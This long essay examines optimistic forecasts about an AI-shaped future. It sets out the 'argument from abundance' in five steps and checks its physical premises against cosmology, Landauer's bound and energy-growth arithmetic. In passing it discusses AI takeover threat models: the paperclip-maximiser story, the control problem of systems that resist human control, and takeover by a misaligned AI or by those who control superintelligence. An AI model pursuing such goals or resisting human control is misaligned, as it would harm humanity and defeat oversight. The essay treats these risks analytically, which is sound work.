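# Optimism about a long-run future shaped by AI, and the assumptions it depends on

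## Optimistic forecasts and the argument from abundance

Optimists about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines able to do most intellectual work to leave the world far better off, over centuries and longer. They include heads of AI companies and even some researchers who study the technology's dangers. Much of their writing relies on the argument from abundance, which holds that AI will let civilisation use vastly more energy and matter than it does now, first on Earth and then in space, and that a civilisation with such resources will do well.

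The physical premise of the argument from abundance is easy to accept in outline. The *cosmic endowment*, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use, is enormous by any human standard. It is much less clear that the optimistic conclusion follows, because abundance does not by itself produce *flourishing*, which means lives going well for those who live them. Flourishing also requires someone to share out the resources, and whoever ends up in charge has to want something worthwhile.

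### The case as its advocates put it

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, often makes the argument from abundance. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, he described robotics and AI as "the path to abundance for all", as Sun (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Outnumber Humans*. According to Akram (2026) in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, he argued that nearly free AI and robots everywhere would set off an economic "explosion", and that the energy to run them would eventually come from space, since "beyond Earth, the Sun rounds up to 100% of all energy". Eleven days later, SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. In the announcement, quoted by Forrester (2026) in *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*, he gave the mission as building "a sentient sun" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars".

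He went further in a webcast from the annual conference of Baron Capital, an investment firm. He said *superintelligence*, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, "will saturate all human needs by far", and forecast extremely high incomes and superb medical care for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* notes that the quoted remarks don't include a way to fund or distribute the income.

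Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, had an even shorter version: "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the line to describe the spirit in which the founders set up the company. "Everything else" includes some problems that intelligence alone has never solved, such as who governs and who owns what.

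Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more guarded than Musk. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a civilisation that has dealt with the risks of powerful AI and uses it to raise the quality of life. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is about whether humanity will reach that point. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social and political systems are mature enough to wield it. He describes much the same future that Musk forecasts, but worries about whether we will get there. Both men are regarded as optimists, so the term needs clarifying.

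### What "optimistic" can mean

Sometimes "optimism" describes a temperament. Musk ended his Davos appearance by urging people to be optimistic because, for quality of life, it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong". That may be sound advice on how to live, but it isn't evidence about how the future will go. It also looks like a poor rule for decisions, because other people suffer from the errors too. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (2024), the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström sees some merit in two worries, that excessive optimism may lead decision-makers to push ahead recklessly with unsafe technology and that excessive pessimism may make researchers and the public give up.

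Some people use "techno-optimism" to mean the belief that technology will advance fast. Häggström rightly sets that usage aside, because how fast technology advances is a separate question from whether the results will be good. Someone can expect superintelligence within a few years and think it will be a disaster, or be cheerful about AI because they think superintelligence will never come. The computer scientist Peter Bentley took the second position at a European Parliament workshop on rational optimism about AI, held in Brussels on 19 October 2017. He argued that each algorithm solves one kind of problem and every new problem takes hard work on a new algorithm, so no machine will advance beyond its makers' control. The speakers' papers were published in March 2018 as the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* and in Spanish as Bentley, Brundage and colleagues'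 *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*.

That reason for calm now looks weak. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offers a stronger version of the same outlook, treating AI as a tool on the scale of electricity or the internet that people can and should keep under control. Its optimism doesn't depend on superintelligence or a cosmic endowment, so it doesn't support the argument from abundance, but it does show that people can be hopeful about AI without that argument.

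Two meanings remain, and they are the ones that make a forecast *optimistic* in the sense that matters from here on. A person may believe that a good long-run outcome is more likely than not. Or a person may believe that the *expected value* of the future is positive, where expected value is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. People slide between these beliefs all the time, and the beliefs can come apart. Take a scale on which 0 is as good as nothing at all, and suppose that the future has a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Then its expected value is

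0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

A future that will very probably be good can still have a negative expected value. If the chance of a good outcome is 90%, the expected value is negative when the bad outcome is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. At 99%, the bad outcome has to be more than 99 times as bad. A future that will probably be bad can also have a positive expected value. For example, a 10% chance of +20 and a 90% chance of −1 average out to +1.1.

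The negative result depends on some outcomes being worse than nothing. If the bad outcome is a quiet extinction, scored at 0, the first gamble averages +0.9, and any chance of success makes the expected value positive. An optimist about expected value therefore has to take a view on how bad the bad futures could be, especially whether they might contain suffering on a vast scale. It is hard to know how to measure this.

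### Whose future

Musk's "light of consciousness" need not be human. Minval Politika's *Маск предсказал мир, в котором роботов будет в десять раз больше* reports that Musk told Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that a self-sufficient settlement on Mars would prolong the existence of mind, both biological and digital. A *digital mind* is a mind running on a computer that may have experiences and interests of its own. If such minds are included, "intelligence will flourish" could be a forecast about human beings, about every being that has experiences (human, animal or artificial), or about intelligence as such, meaning the capacity to solve problems and rearrange matter, whether or not anybody feels anything.

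A well-known thought experiment shows how optimistic forecasts about intelligence spreading through space could come true without any life going well. In the version Häggström tells in his 2018 paper for the Parliament, an AI runs a paperclip factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its engineers keep improving it until, more or less by accident, it begins to improve itself and becomes superintelligent. It keeps its goal, so it turns the planet into paperclips, people included, and then expands into space to do the same with the solar system and the galaxy. Häggström says the story is a deliberate caricature and that he knows of nobody who fears literal paperclips. In the story, intelligence does spread across the stars and uses the cosmic endowment very efficiently, but every human is dead, and if the machine has no experiences, no life is going well anywhere.

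If humanity's successors are digital minds with rich and happy lives, a forecast about all beings with experiences might succeed while the forecast about humans fails completely. If humans instead live in luxury on the labour of digital minds that suffer, the human forecast succeeds and the wider one may well fail, depending on the numbers. The line between humans and their successors is not sharp either. Vinding notes in *Thoughts on AI pause* that a future "dominated by AI" covers rule by machine-learning software, rule by brain emulations (minds copied from brains into computers), and people who stay in power while gradually upgrading their own brains until most of their intelligence is artificial. The paperclip story involves human extinction, but few people would describe the last of these futures that way.

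Musk's "all human needs" is a promise to people alive now and their descendants, while his "light of consciousness" is a promise to any conscious being. Evidence for the second promise does not support the first, but people enthusiastic about humanity's future in space often move from one to the other without saying so.

### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument from abundance goes like this:

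1. Vast resources are within reach of a civilisation that starts from Earth.
2. Growth driven by AI makes those resources usable.
3. Greater wealth makes lives go better.
4. Institutions spread the wealth and keep it from being destroyed.
5. Those who direct the wealth aim at good outcomes.

Therefore the long-run future will go well.

Steps 1 and 2 are matters of physics, engineering and economics. Physics can settle much of step 1, and few people in the debate dispute its broad claim. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, says it appears likely that people will eventually be able to spread through the galaxy. Step 3 is partly empirical, because one can check whether richer people have lived better, and partly philosophical, because it depends on what "better" means. Steps 4 and 5 are about institutions and values.

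The public statements deal mostly with the physical part of the argument. In an interview with Ron Baron, reported in Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô*, Musk observed that even a millionfold rise in energy use would draw on only a small part of the Sun's capacity. Even granting this, he covers step 4 with only the words "for all". Kiến Thức's *Elon Musk tin robot Optimus sẽ xóa bỏ đói nghèo toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese report on his promise that Tesla's humanoid robots will end poverty, points out that if a small group of firms or individuals owns most of the robots, the wealth the robots create may not reach everyone else.

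Timing is also a problem. Amodei thinks AI is moving too fast for political institutions to keep up. Success at step 1 creates new work for step 4, because resources such as asteroids need good ownership laws once people can reach them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists allocating newly valuable resources beyond Earth among the challenges people must meet before they can enjoy the gains.

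Musk has offered something like an answer to step 5. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Peter Diamandis that he could not stop AI, and that by taking part "I can try to steer it in a good direction" (quoted in R&D World, 2026). Perhaps he can, but a forecast about the whole long-run future that relies on this depends on one man having good intentions, keeping them, and prevailing over rivals who presumably think their own intentions are good too.

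Step 5 also covers the goals of AI systems. Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it pursues the goals its designers or users intend. People need alignment to direct anything once AI systems do most of the work, but it is only part of step 5, because a perfectly aligned system could still serve a tyrant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by a misaligned AI.

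A greater quantity of resources cannot make up for weakness in steps 4 and 5, because resources can be used for harm as well as good. A society with far more energy can cure more diseases, but it can also fight larger wars or watch its citizens more closely. The first two steps of the argument therefore increase the scale of whatever outcome the last two produce.

The best reply in defense of the argument from abundance is that its steps are connected. People may fight less when there is plenty, and generosity may cost the very rich little. If so, steps 1 and 2 make step 4 easier. I would not dismiss this, but it is an additional claim about how people behave.

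 It needs evidence of its own, from history and from the study of institutions, and the size of the Sun supplies none.

### Conditional optimism and "Scaling Up Humanity"

On 20 September 2026 Musk posted a video of robots, gleaming cities and settlements on other planets, with the comment "this is the future we shall bring into being". Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the video and wrote a column about it for RedState (2026). He called himself a techno-optimist, but added that none of it is guaranteed and that technology cannot protect liberty on people's behalf. Musk's "shall" expresses unconditional optimism that the good future is coming, while Kendal's optimism is conditional on people doing certain things, which they may fail to do.

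Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford, had worked out the conditional position at length in *Scaling Up Humanity* (2018), his contribution to the European Parliament's collection. He starts from the point that AI is unusual among technologies because software is easy to copy and runs fast, so a system that is competent at a task can perform it on an enormous scale. People can also give a powerful system almost any goal, which Brundage considers a source of both the risk and the opportunity.

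He then names four things that have to go right. People must solve the *control problem*, which means finding out how to build AI systems that do what their makers want and don't cause harm while learning, misread instructions or resist human control. They must also avoid an undue concentration of power and wealth, get through races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead of one another, and contain malicious uses. Of the five steps, the control problem belongs to step 5 and the races to step 4, while concentration of power and malicious use involve both.

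Brundage then assumes that people have met these conditions. He openly says that the paper examines one side of the issue and is not a prediction. He gives three reasons to expect very large benefits if the conditions are met.

The first is that AI could speed up nearly any task, including scientific research, up to the limits set by physics. It could hasten the development of the means to settle space, which would open up huge amounts of land and materials. The second is that AI could improve coordination. Many conflicts persist because neither side can verify that the other will cooperate, even though both would gain from cooperation. AI could monitor agreements on arms control or the environment more closely than human inspectors can. The third is a society of leisure, in which machines do all the unwanted work and people spend their time on art, learning, games, children and friends.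 Brundage sees no clear physical limit on producing high living standards at scale once machines can do every task, so he suggests that life for everyone could be at least as good as any human life has ever been.

The coordination argument is an attempt to derive step 4 from step 2, and it shows how hard that is. It relies on surveillance, which Brundage acknowledges governments have a documented record of abusing. His technical remedies are code that auditors can check and forms of encryption that let a system analyse data without exposing them to anyone. But someone has to choose to install those safeguards and leave them in place. Later in the same paper, he warns that automated surveillance and coercion could make an authoritarian state more resilient than any before it. So AI helps institutions cooperate if they are already fairly good, but good institutions are close to what that cooperation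 was supposed to secure.

Brundage's optimism is conditional, but he claims more than that things will go well if nothing goes wrong. He makes a substantive claim about how large the benefits would be, which would be false if, say, people turned out to be miserable without paid work. He also treats AI as necessary for each of the three benefits, a working hypothesis that he does little to defend. He does not estimate the probability that the conditions will hold. He ends by saying that he knows of no reason why the political difficulties should be insuperable, which does not show that they are likely to be overcome.

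People with very different expectations can agree that the future will be good if a certain condition is met, because that claim doesn't include the probability of meeting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book about superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, they write that if humanity avoids wiping itself out the future is "likely (though not certain) to be wonderful for everyone". They are rather strong conditional optimists, who could accept much of Musk's description of the future and still reject his forecast because they think the condition is unlikely to be met on the present course.

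Their reason bears on step 5. Someone could predict that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. Many stories could lead to this outcome, but it is so specific that it will not happen unless whatever forces are steering the world aim at it. They argue that a future good for humans is a similarly narrow target, and that current methods give people little ability to choose what an AI steers towards. Critics can deny that the target is so narrow, but if it is anything close to that, no amount of energy will make a good future likely by luck.

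Which condition a person is hopeful about also matters. Häggström separates the technical question of whether people can solve alignment from the social question of whether they can collectively decide not to build an AI that might wipe them out. Beliefs about the social question can be self-fulfilling, because a company or government that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back. He thinks pessimism about the technical question does less damage, because researchers will still find the problem interesting. His example of a bad combination is *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 report by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was hopeful about alignment, despaired of restraint by China, and recommended that the United States race ahead as fast as possible. Häggström called this combination "super dangerous", though he admired the report's account of the AI laboratories.

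## Cosmic resources and their physical limits

Step 1, that vast resources are within reach, is the best supported of the five steps in the argument from abundance. But the estimates people quote for it combine well-measured quantities with guesses about future engineering, and the largest estimates depend mostly on the guesses.

### From the Sun to the edge of reach

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts (1.2 × 10¹³). A figure of 2 × 10¹³ is probably more accurate today, but the difference is too small to matter here. By Ord's figure, Musk's millionfold rise in energy use would require about one thirty-millionth of the Sun's output.

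Larger scales follow by multiplication. The last column below divides Ord's figures by his estimate of present human use.

| Source | Power (watts) | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human civilisation now | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 3 × 10¹³ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 3 × 10³³ |

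Ord uses the term *affectable universe* for the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could still reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and he estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light years from Earth, but less than 5% of its galaxies are still within reach.

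The boundary exists because the expansion of space is speeding up. Light sent towards a distant galaxy today moves at a constant speed, but space stretches as it travels, so each year it crosses a smaller part of a map showing the galaxies where they are now. On the standard model of cosmology, cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, the light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of that map during the first doubling, 4.3 billion during the second, 2.2 billion during the third, and so on. However long it travelled, the total would never exceed 17.3 billion. Ord's full calculation, which accounts for the expansion not yet having reached that steady doubling rate, gives 16.5 billion.

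The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a cluster of 55 galaxies that gravity will hold together as space expands. In about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to reach any galaxy outside the group.

We know much less about how much of this matter a civilisation could use than about how much there is. Ord notes that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or thin gas spread between the galaxies. But stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation with better methods could get much more energy from a star than its light provides. Matter spiralling into a black hole, for example, turns 5.7% of its mass into light. The power figures in the table measure only starlight, and the power available to a real civilisation might be far lower or well above that.

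### Counting potential lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, turned such resources into a number of people. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that contains our own, and asked how many lives go unlived for each second that humanity delays settling it. The calculation has four moves:

1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. A computer built around a star and powered by it could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so all the stars together could support 10⁵⁵.
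3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so 10⁵⁵ would run 10³⁸ minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He also gives a version without digital minds. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives.

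| Input | Value | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | Rough estimate based on astronomical measurement |
| Operations per second from one star | 10⁴² | Assumed, from an unpublished manuscript on star-powered computers |
| Operations per second in a brain | 10¹⁷ or less | Estimated, with wide disagreement |
| Simulated brains have experiences | Yes | Assumed |
| Biological people per star | 10¹⁰ | Assumed |
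| The lives would be worth living | Yes | Assumed |

Only the first row rests on measurement. Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge, which is fair for his purpose, since removing ten zeros from the larger estimate would still leave an enormous loss. The answers to the two yes-or-no rows do matter. If simulated brains have no experiences, the estimate of 10²⁹ falls to zero and only the biological one is left. If the lives would be bad, the value of creating them becomes negative. Bostrom defends the assumption that they would be good by saying that people commonly regard even present lives as worthwhile, and that a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide minimally favourable conditions. It seems likely enough that such a civilisation could do so, but whether it would choose to is a question for steps 4 and 5.

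In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argues that making sure we eventually settle space matters far more than doing it quickly, though readers sometimes take the paper as a case for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades. For a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being, cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figures suggest that this estimate is, if anything, cautious. The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion, so it would take 50 million years to lose 1% of its volume.

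Speed matters more to people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, nobody loses out by never being born. Present people gain from the cosmic endowment only if they live long enough to enjoy it, so Bostrom says they must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### Whether cosmology calls for haste

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that cosmology bears on present policy. He imagines a civilisation whose astronomers believe that the expansion of the universe is slowing down. Its people expect to reach ever more galaxies and to survive indefinitely, so they see no reason to rush and attend to art and the quality of life. Then new observations show that the expansion is accelerating, which means that their future is finite and that there is a limit to how far they can go.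 They start spending money on settling other stars. Ćirković thinks that humanity is living through a milder version of this revolution.

The story depends on a conjecture that intelligent communities tend, other things being equal, to maximise their total number of *observer-moments*, or short slices of conscious experience. Ćirković calls the conjecture highly uncertain and uses it as a working hypothesis. Without it, the imagined civilisation might learn about the expansion and carry on as before.

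He estimates that each century of delay loses 5 × 10⁴⁶ potential human lifetimes in the same supercluster, over a hundred million times Bostrom's figure. He takes the energy of all the starlight that goes unused in the supercluster in a century, works out how many bits of information it could process, and divides by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being. Bostrom refers to an earlier estimate of this kind and objects that no known technology comes close to using all the lost energy. Theיסcalculation may also misinterpret Dyson's figure. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by the physicists Krauss and Starkman, describes 10²³ bits as the information a person processes in one moment of consciousness, lasting about a second. If so, the division gives a number of moments, not lifetimes. An 80-year life has about 2.5 billion seconds, so the corrected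 loss would be about 2 × 10³⁷ lives per century, roughly a fifth of Bostrom's 10³⁸. The two methods share few inputs, and the rough agreement may well be luck.

Ćirković also counts existential risk as a reason to expand into space early, because a civilisation confined to one planet is easier to destroy. This is a serious point, but it supports haste only if hurrying doesn't itself raise the risk, and that is disputed when AI is the means of expansion. The acceleration of the universe adds very little pressure of its own, because the loss is only one part in five billion per year.

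### From energy to thought

Bostrom's second move, from a star to a number of computations, needs a check against physics. *Landauer's bound* gives the minimum energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, 300 K, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.73 K, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the same energy is enough for 110 times as many erasures.

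Under Landauer's limit, the Sun's output could power about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second at room temperature. That would allow over 100,000 erasures for each of Bostrom's 10⁴² operations per second. His figure is therefore consistent with the limit, although nobody has shown that such a machine can be built.

A civilisation could process more information with the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Ćirković and Radujkov's *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* uses the same relation to estimate what a planetary system with the mass of the Sun could support at 2.73 K, the current temperature of the cosmic background radiation. A civilisation that could turn all the system's ordinary matter into energy without waste could process about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits. Ord estimates that the background will be a trillion times colder in 500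 billion years, so the same energy could process a trillion times as many bits. The temperature stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at roughly 10⁻³⁰ K.

Ord treats this as an upper limit. Hardware that works at such temperatures may be impossible, and he notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned whether waiting helps at all. If it does, the estimates of lives lost per second are much less troubling, because they are based on what a civilisation could do with the energy today. Most of the thinking it will ever do might happen hundreds of billions of years from now, powered by the mass that stars never burned.

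### Whether thought could last forever

In his 1979 paper *Time Without End*, Dyson proposed a way for life to continue forever. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than material, so a creature copied into a colder body would have the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast and each thought would take half as much energy, so it would use a quarter of the power. A creature that kept cooling would therefore get more and more thought from each joule.

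Dyson noted that the creature has to radiate its waste heat, but its maximum rate of radiation falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, it can no longer radiate heat as fast as it produces it. He suggested that the creature could hibernate, thinking in bursts and continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps.

Krauss and Starkman set out the mathematics. Let the temperature fall over time as t⁻ᵖ, where p sets how quickly, and let the fraction of time spent awake fall in the same proportion. Then

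total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt, and total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt.

When p = 0.4, the first integrand is t⁻⁰·⁸, so total experience grows without limit, while the second is t⁻¹·², so total energy use stays finite. The same is true for any p above 1/3 and no greater than 1/2. In theory, then, a finite store of energy can support an infinite amount of experience.

A finite store of energy cannot support endless thought in an accelerating universe. Such a universe has its own faint background radiation, which never cools below about 10⁻³⁰ K, and a creature can get colder than its surroundings only by spending energy on refrigeration. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy that never falls, so the store runs out after a finite number of thoughts.

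Krauss and Starkman go further and argue that the scheme fails in any universe that expands forever. They calculate that a civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy, even when an infinite amount eventually comes within its horizon, because matter thins out faster than machines can gather it. The hibernating creature also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while no one is awake to repair it. A finite amount of matter also has finite memory, so a mind must erase old thoughts to have new ones, and each erasure uses energy. A mind could perhaps shuffle the same data forever, but they do not consider that life.

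The last argument assumes that consciousness has a physical, computational basis, and all the arguments set aside exotic possibilities such as creating new universes. In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues accept that every civilisation must end, and ask whether a dying one could send its knowledge into a newly forming region of the universe. In one version, it launches sturdy containers in the hope that a new region engulfs one, but black holes would almost certainly swallow them first. The civilisation would need more than e to the power of 10¹²² containers for one to be likely to get through; for comparison, e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

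Frank Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, holds that life will last to the end of time and that its knowledge will grow without limit. This requires a universe that is finite in extent and eventually collapses. Gravitational energy is negative, and in a collapse it falls towards minus infinity. The total energy of such a universe is zero, so the positive energy available to life can rise without limit as the end approaches. Life would fit an infinite amount of experience into the collapse, whereas Dyson's creatures would spread theirs over endless time.

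Tipler thinks the laws of physics make this outcome necessary as well as possible. He starts from *unitarity*, the principle in quantum mechanics that the present state of the universe fixes its past as well as its future, and argues that we can equally describe events as working backwards from a final goal. But being able to calculate the past from the future doesn't imply that anyone will be alive in that future. His argument therefore depends on a further claim, that quantum mechanics, general relativity and the second law of thermodynamics are consistent only if life survives in a closed universe. Few people would accept that without a lot of persuasion.

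The universe's accelerating expansion is a clear problem for Tipler. He allows for a period of acceleration, but his theory requires the expansion to eventually stop and reverse. Krauss and Starkman considered the evidence for endless expansion overwhelming. The argument from abundance depends little on who is right, because even Krauss and Starkman allow that life with our kind of metabolism could, in principle, continue for more than 10⁵⁰ years. But a forecast of infinite value requires either Dyson or Tipler to be right.

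### If dark energy is changing

All the distances so far assume that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density as space expands. Cosmologists use w for its pressure divided by its energy density, which equals −1 if the density is constant. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of that value.

In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Its data, combined with measurements of exploding stars and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, fitted a changing w better than a constant one. The preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team used. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. The spread also suggests that some of the effect could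 come from the catalogues.

In Ord's analysis, how many galaxies a civilisation could reach depends on dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, w. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached, though the boundary lies somewhat further out than it would if w were exactly −1. DESI's best fits for the present value fall in this range. If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, the boundary disappears, and a traveller could reach any number of galaxies given enough time. If w falls below −1 and stays there, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so waiting to use resources would be a bad mistake.

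The DESI fits describe how the universe has expanded up to now, and extending them over the next hundred billion years is guesswork. Even without a boundary, Ord doubts that usable resources would be infinite, because most matter may have decayed before anyone reaches it, and other civilisations would be expanding too. He still thinks Dyson's scheme "may just be possible" in such a universe, but Krauss and Starkman deny this. Tipler's scenario requires the universe to collapse, so weaker dark energy alone would not be enough.

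### Travel between galaxies

A spacecraft may be unable to reach some galaxies that light can reach. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that launching probes to every reachable galaxy would be a fairly modest project for a civilisation that had learned to capture the energy of its star. The title refers to the six hours of the Sun's output that the launches would need. The plan relies on probes that copy themselves on arrival, so that one probe can settle a whole galaxy. Tipler describes the same method inside the Milky Way. With present rockets, a probe would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, but its descendants could visit every star system in the galaxy within 100 million years. At a tenth of light speed, they would need a few million years. How soon anyone could build such probes depends on the growth expected in step 2.

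The amount of matter a craft can reach depends heavily on its speed. A craft that averages a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far as light, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about 20 million galaxies instead of 20 billion. A craft that coasts the whole way doesn't get as far, because the expansion of space slows it down. Ord estimates that this reduces the distance by up to half. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a craft starting from Earth's position can't escape the Milky Way.

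Travelling close to the speed of light takes far more energy at launch, makes collisions with dust much more violent, and makes stopping harder. At any speed, the craft must still work after millions of years in the dark. Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. If anyone settles the distant galaxies, it will probably be machines, perhaps carrying digital minds, so the largest numbers in the argument from abundance apply least clearly to humans.

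Settlers who travel more than about 8.2 billion light years, halfway to the edge of the affectable universe, can never return or send a message home. Ord warns that over such long periods a civilisation's values might drift until something quite different had replaced it. The founders could therefore settle those galaxies without controlling what happens there.

### Other claimants

The estimates also assume that nobody else will have settled any of the galaxies before we arrive. Bostrom admits in a footnote that we can be less sure of this for larger regions, which is partly why he limited his estimate to one supercluster.

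Tipler is confident that there is no other intelligent species in our part of the universe. He argues that most planets like Earth are billions of years older than ours, so most intelligent species should be too, and that copies of a single self-copying probe from any of them would have filled the galaxy by now: "If they existed, they would be here." He also cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet with single-celled life is below one in 10 to the power of a million. Nobody can estimate such a probability with any precision, because we have only one planet to study.

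The silence has other possible explanations. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) considers two besides rarity: rapid expansion may be unsustainable, or extraterrestrials may be widespread but hidden. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist in our galaxy, even at the same time, without ever detecting one another.

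These explanations have very different consequences for an optimist. If intelligence is rare, the resources are probably available to us. If civilisations are common but die young, the resources are just as available, but ours may also die before it can use them. If rapid expansion always fails, step 1 is in doubt, because no civilisation manages to reach other galaxies.

The affectable universe is an upper limit on humanity's share, because hidden or distant civilisations could claim part of it. Ord points out that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to us when we first saw it. One that delayed any visible activity could stay hidden until it arrived. Two expanding civilisations would eventually meet, and physics alone would not determine what they did next. Even within one civilisation, someone would have to decide who may claim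 a star.

Still, step 1 needs only the Sun, not all 20 billion galaxies. The Sun puts out trillions of times the power that people now use, and that estimate doesn't depend on intergalactic probes or digital minds. The supply is finite, and it would be just as large for Häggström's paperclip machine as for a civilisation that wanted everyone to live well.

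## Technological growth driven by AI

Step 2 of the argument from abundance is that growth driven by AI will make the resources of space usable. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun's total power is 20 trillion times that, so using all of it would take about 44 doublings of energy use.

How long they take depends on the growth rate. At 2.3% a year, energy use grows roughly tenfold each century. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* uses 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive growth" of the world economy. Applying that rate to energy assumes that energy use grows as fast as output. The last column shows a civilisation that doubles its energy use every year.

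| Power to reach | Doublings from today | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that Earth intercepts | 13 | 405 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's full output | 44 | 1,350 | 117 | 44 |
| The Milky Way's full output | 81 | 2,460 | 213 | 81 |

The schedule in the last row is impossible to meet, because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light. Using as much power as the Sun emits would not violate any law of physics. But about 31 of the 44 doublings come after a civilisation already uses as much power as sunlight delivers to Earth. Most of the growth therefore has to happen in space, with machines that nobody has built.

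People who discuss this growth often conflate three claims: that it is physically possible, that it will happen, and that it will happen soon. A forecast about the long-run future depends on the second claim but not the third. The affectable universe shrinks so slowly that a delay of 1,350 years would put less than a millionth of it out of reach. Most of the debate about AI and growth is about the next few decades, though, and an optimist and a sceptic can disagree sharply about dates while agreeing on everything that step 2 requires.

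### How AI could change growth

Output depends on capital (machines, tools and buildings), labour and ideas. Ideas are unusual because any number of people can use the same one at once. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth, gives the example of the chain rule in calculus. It doesn't become scarce when more people use it, whereas a building gets more crowded. Doubling capital and labour should therefore double output even without new ideas, and it also provides more people and equipment to find new ones.

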